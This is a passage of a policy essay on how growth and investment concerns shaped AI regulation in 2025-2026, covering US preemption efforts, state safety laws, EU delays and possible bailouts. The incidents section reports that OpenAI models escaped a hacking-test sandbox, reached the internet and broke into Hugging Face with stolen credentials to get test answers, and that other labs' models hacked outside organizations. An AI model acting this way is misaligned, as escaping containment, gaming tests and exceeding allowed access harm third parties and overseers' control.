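One reason may be that a data center's drawbacks fall directly on the people living nearby, while it creates few permanent jobs and the growth it adds is spread across the country. National officials have more reason to worry about losing the investment. Days after the election, President Trump threatened to penalize American companies that build data centers overseas. Such penalties would make building abroad a weaker alternative for companies turned away by American states.

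## AI rules made and blocked in 2025 and 2026

Officials seldom admit that they go easy on an industry because they fear losing its investment, but several have done so with AI. President Trump has cited growth, investment and competition with China as reasons to stop states from regulating AI. He made similar arguments after AI systems broke into other companies' computers in 2026. He has had mixed success. Congress twice declined to block state AI laws in 2025, and California, home to most of the leading AI companies, passed a safety law anyway.

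### The Senate vote and the executive order

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to preempt state AI laws, meaning to override them with federal law, by putting a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill. They later changed the ban so that only states that held back from regulating AI could receive certain federal subsidies. Supporters said that a patchwork of state laws was slowing American companies in their competition with China. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". The ban was the top priority of major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

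On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the budget bill. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes opposition from governors of both parties, including most Republican governors. But the margin overstates the ban's unpopularity. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the Senate Commerce Committee, had been negotiating a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that exempted laws protecting children and musicians. Blackburn, whose state has a large country music industry and a law against AI imitations of singers' voices, withdrew her support the night before the vote. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" with her support, then voted to remove the ban. The only senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis, opposed the whole budget bill.

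In November the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried to put a similar ban into the annual defense bill. Trump backed the idea and wrote that overregulation by the states was "threatening to undermine this Growth Engine", according to Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025). Congress left the ban out again. Trump then announced an executive order, according to Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* (2025).

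Trump signed the order on 11 December. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), credits his policies with "trillions of dollars of investments" and says the country is "in a race with adversaries". He warns in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that without a single federal standard China "will easily catch us".

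A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump relied on lawsuits and federal funding. He told the attorney general to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court, and he told the Commerce Department to list the most "onerous" ones. States on the list could lose part of their share of a $42.5 billion broadband program. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law, but told them not to propose overriding state laws on child safety or most state laws on data centers. The exception for data center laws is odd if the aim was to protect investment, since data centers absorb so much of it. It may reflect how unpopular data centers had become with local voters.

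Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, answered that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the administration's campaign had stalled in the courts by June 2026. Trump wanted lighter rules to promote growth, but state laws remained in force.

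### The first state safety laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had used the growth argument himself in 2024, when he vetoed a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to undergo outside safety audits, build in a way to shut down their systems and accept clearer legal liability for harm. He agreed that safety protocols were necessary but feared "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". Several of the largest developers had fiercely opposed the bill.

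In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law than the bill he had vetoed in 2024. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls it a compromise that required openness instead of imposing control. Large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state and publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents involving at least 50 deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion of theft or damage. According to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), legislators weakened this bill too, giving up some of its safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied them. Newsom's reason for the 2024 veto fits structural power, while the 2025 lobbying was instrumental power.

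New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, days after Trump's order. Before signing, she obtained changes that reduced the maximum fines and brought the act close to California's law, and she presented the similarity as a common standard for companies. Illinois has since passed a similar law. Complaints about a patchwork of state laws led politicians in these states to copy each other instead of giving up on regulation.

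### The AI incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI models had broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment for trying out dangerous software, and had turned off some of their safeguards. The models got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face's co-founder counted 17,000 attacks on its network within a very short time, according to the Romanian report *Compania atacată de un agent AI scăpat de sub control* (Mediafax).

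Other companies then checked their own records. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three break-ins. The table draws mainly on the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The last two rows, about people who used AI tools to commit crimes, come from HuffPost Greece's *Reuters* (2026) and the Greek news site Enikos, which summarized a Washington Post article.

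| Event | What happened | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's models escaped a test | Access to confidential data and test answers |
| Australian health statistics portal, June | An OpenAI agent got into a government site | No access to personal information, according to the government |
| Security tests at Google, Anthropic and Meta | Models hacked seven outside organizations in total | Limited, as far as the companies have disclosed |
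| Online shops, from September | A hacker's AI agents breached more than 100 companies for about $5,000 | Little, according to the large companies that commented |
| South Korean financial firms | Criminals used an AI hacking tool called ARTEX | Theft of about 67,000 people's details |

No AI incident so far compares with the 2008 financial crisis, when nearly nine million Americans lost their jobs. None of these incidents killed anyone, and no report puts the damage from any of them near California's $1 billion threshold. The law's reporting requirement for developers was too narrow to cover break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. Still, these incidents are the first chance to see how governments respond when AI causes trouble during an investment boom.

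### What Washington did

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of the House introduced two safety bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

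Most of the FRONTIER Act predates the break-in. Its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, had published a 269-page draft of a wider bill on 4 June. The draft combined audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day with a three-year ban on state laws about how companies build AI models. Blackburn had published a rival draft in March that would override only state laws that conflicted with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" in September, when no part of the package had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

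That month a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the claim that AI would destroy the world a hoax.

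This exchange fits Lindblom and Block's view that officials protect investment whether or not business asks them to. The heads of four companies wanted to slow down, and the president objected on the industry's behalf. But the executives may not have wanted binding rules, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would suit any company afraid of falling behind.

On 29 September Trump, Amodei, Musk and other company leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board to review the audit results. Some were already doing these things or had promised to, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it can't be enforced in court. The same day he said he would "never stifle the growth"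 of a technology "bigger than the industrial revolution". Musk compared the accord to companies "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than each grading its own (Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, 2026).

The House scheduled only one AI-related bill for mid-September, its last week before the election recess: the Ratepayer Protection Act, which passed 417 to 3. It would tell state utility regulators to consider making data centers pay the full cost of their power supply. Its Republican sponsor, Gabe Evans, said the country must "outcompete Communist China" but not at the expense of families and small businesses, according to Financial Express' *Trump's 'next oil' boom targeted in new US bill*. Lawmakers dealt with electricity costs, which voters had noticed, before break-ins, which had affected few voters.

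The federal government has sometimes been strict. According to Mediafax, it ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to restrict access to its models on national security grounds, but later lifted the restrictions. Competition with China can also be a reason for tighter rules. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. In November 2026, after the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, members of both parties pushed to put stricter export controls into the next defense bill. Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, which it did 11 days after he resigned (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

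Democrats will control Congress from January, and Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would override only weaker state laws and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

### California's change of mind

On 18 September 2026 Newsom asked state agencies to recommend tougher rules, including some he had vetoed two years earlier. He had recently signed two laws that set standards for AI auditors and create a public register of them, but companies do not have to use the auditors. In November the agencies proposed mandatory safety standards and outside testing at every stage of development. They also proposed letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor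 of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would still have to act on most of this.

AI was more important to California's economy in 2026 than in 2024, yet Newsom moved toward stricter rules. The incidents seem to have changed his position. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had also changed theirs, and they now say they will accept outside monitoring. Newsom is also a likely presidential candidate in 2028, and most voters in his party want AI regulated. His reversal shows that a governor can give the growth argument less weight once the danger seems real, even without a major disaster.

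### Europe's postponement

The European Union had a broad AI law before the boom in investment. Its AI Act of 2024 places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Companies must document and reduce the risks and make sure people can step in. The duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most of these uses, and a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

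Supporters of the postponement argued that Europe was losing ground to the United States and China. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had warned in a 2024 report on competitiveness that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the aircraft maker Airbus, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused, then proposed a delay that November. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed to comply, so the delay also had a practical reason and is hard to describe as giving in to industry.

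When they postponed the rules, European officials were thinking of an AI industry they hoped to attract, much as American officials were with stablecoins, and of the manufacturers and banks that wanted to use AI. Europe has few large AI developers, so AI's present economic weight cannot explain the postponement. Even a small industry can benefit if officials act on the growth they hope for.

The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude or sexual images of real people, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers added the ban after Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualized images of women and children around the start of 2026. The European Commission announced in December that the ban had begun to apply. Parliament and governments took less than a year to ban a product that contributes almost nothing to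 growth, while they postponed duties that affect hiring, lending and manufacturing. That fits the claim that economic importance protects an industry, but the harm from fake nude images is also easier to identify, and companies can obey a ban without a technical standard.

### After a market crash

AI could cause a financial crisis like that of 2008 if the value of AI companies' shares and debt collapsed, which would leave the companies short of money and asking for help. It could also cause a safety accident, such as a cyberattack that cut off electricity, while investment was still booming. The companies would then still have all their economic importance.

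*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from a policy center at Vanderbilt University, is about the financial danger. It cites J.P. Morgan's forecast of $5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure over five years, which would take about $650 billion of revenue a year to justify. Revenue has grown quickly since then. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026), but even double that amount is only 5% of the $650 billion.

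Ramzanali distinguishes a bubble that mostly hurts the technology industry, like the one that burst in 2000, from a crash that spreads through lenders to the whole economy. The paper's case for the second outcome relies partly on an estimate that AI produced over 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025, but that estimate ignores imports. Its argument about private loans and companies that invest in their own customers is stronger, because outsiders can't easily see who would bear the losses.

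Ramzanali argues that Congress should draft its response now because lawmakers in a hurry shelve the reforms that take longest to prepare. The response would include limits on circular investments and hidden debt, fraud prosecutions, and a public computing service that uses abandoned data centers. It would also include an AI version of the Glass-Steagall Act, the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from securities trading. The AI version would separate companies that develop AI from those that own the data centers. Like the cap on bank size that the Senate rejected in 2010, this would reduce the companies' economic weight instead of only regulating their conduct.

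Other items on the list, such as a ban on advertising based on personal data, have little to do with a crash. Opponents could reasonably say that advocates already had these goals and are looking for an emergency to justify them. But advocates often have to prepare their proposals in advance, because a focusing event may hold the public's attention for only a few months.

### Promises not to bail out AI companies

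A crash would also bring requests for bailouts. On 29 October 2026 Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, with 11 other House Democrats, introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies. It opposes emergency lending, capital injections and large payoffs to departing executives, and calls for help to go to workers and retirees instead. Senator Adam Schiff of California has planned a similar resolution, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). The House resolution only states an opinion, so a later Congress could ignore it.

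The idea has some support on the right. Townhall, a conservative site, argued that investors would examine AI companies more carefully if they did not expect a rescue. It objected to OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake to the government because officials might hesitate to let a company fail if the public owned part of it. Ramzanali also opposes bailouts but would accept public shareholdings in exchange for any relief.

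Lawmakers find it hard to keep promises made during a boom once a panic starts. In 2008 the House rejected the bank rescue, then passed a revised version four days later. The October resolution would be especially difficult to honor because it covers financial institutions as well as AI companies. *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*, published by Common Dreams, quotes a draft stating that Congress must refuse "additional funds or exceptional regulatory support" to either. A government could let an AI developer go bankrupt and sell its data centers, but letting a large bank or insurer fail would be much harder.

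A government can give an industry regulatory support without spending money. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use the term "covert bailout" for looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition that props up struggling companies. They count a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November 2026 as one because it would make data centers easier to build. They also note that on 12 November, as investors were selling AI shares, the White House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. Their article is an opinion piece, and the timing does not prove that the selloff caused the White House to act. But if they are right, a weaker industry can sometimes win lighter rules by asking for help.

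A crash would still weaken companies' threat to withhold investment. If companies needed public money, officials could demand new rules in exchange, as long as they were willing to refuse the money. American officials had similar leverage in October 2008, when banks needed government help, and used it mainly to get every large bank to take part in the rescue.

### After an accident during a boom

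AI companies would probably not need public money after a safety accident, so officials would have nothing to trade for stricter rules and would have to pass a law. The companies could warn that the law would reduce jobs and investment, and growth figures would make the warning more persuasive. The federal response to the Hugging Face break-in, a voluntary accord signed while the president praised "unbelievable growth", looks like a mild example of this pressure. But it is a poor guide to a serious accident because so few people were hurt.

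Safety rules might cost much less than such warnings imply. If five companies each spent an extra $1 billion a year on testing and audits, the total would be 0.7% of the $700 billion that the largest technology companies planned to spend in 2026. The $1 billion figure is invented but generous. A rule that delayed new models by six months could cost the companies far more. The growth argument is therefore stronger against limits on the speed of development than against audits or incident reports, though officials often use it against all three.

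An accident could also cause a crash by convincing investors that customers would stop using AI or that governments would severely restrict it. Lawmakers would then be writing safety rules while considering a rescue, and the companies' lenders might persuade officials to delay strict rules until the markets calmed.

### The case for light rules

Many people favor light rules for reasons that do not depend on the industry's size. One is the cost of complying with different laws in every state, which a large company can afford more easily than a start-up. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). Other reasons are that the harm so far has been small and that hacking is already a crime.

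Rules for American developers may also miss much of the danger. The hacker who breached more than 100 companies combined Anthropic's coding tool with DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Stricter American law could have applied only to Anthropic's tool. The Washington Post article that Enikos summarized argues that fears of machines with goals of their own distract from the present danger of people using very capable hacking software against each other. If so, better computer security might prevent more harm than shutdown switches.

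Early laws can also target the wrong problem, as California's did with its narrow definition of a reportable incident. Shri Narayanan, a professor at the University of Southern California, defended the White House accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, and said that innovation also makes AI models safer.

The main reply is based on the incidents. OpenAI chose to run a hacking test with reduced safeguards, and the sandbox failed. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) argues that companies racing each other should not make such decisions alone. A law could require stronger containment or prompt disclosure without limiting what the company builds.

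The complaint about a patchwork is an argument for uniform rules, and a strict federal law would solve that problem as well as a lenient one. In their June draft, Obernolte and Trahan tried to combine a single standard with audits and fines. In his executive order, Trump asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard, and he has since rejected calls for "guardrails" of any kind. He needs a further argument for those positions, and the one he gives most often is growth.
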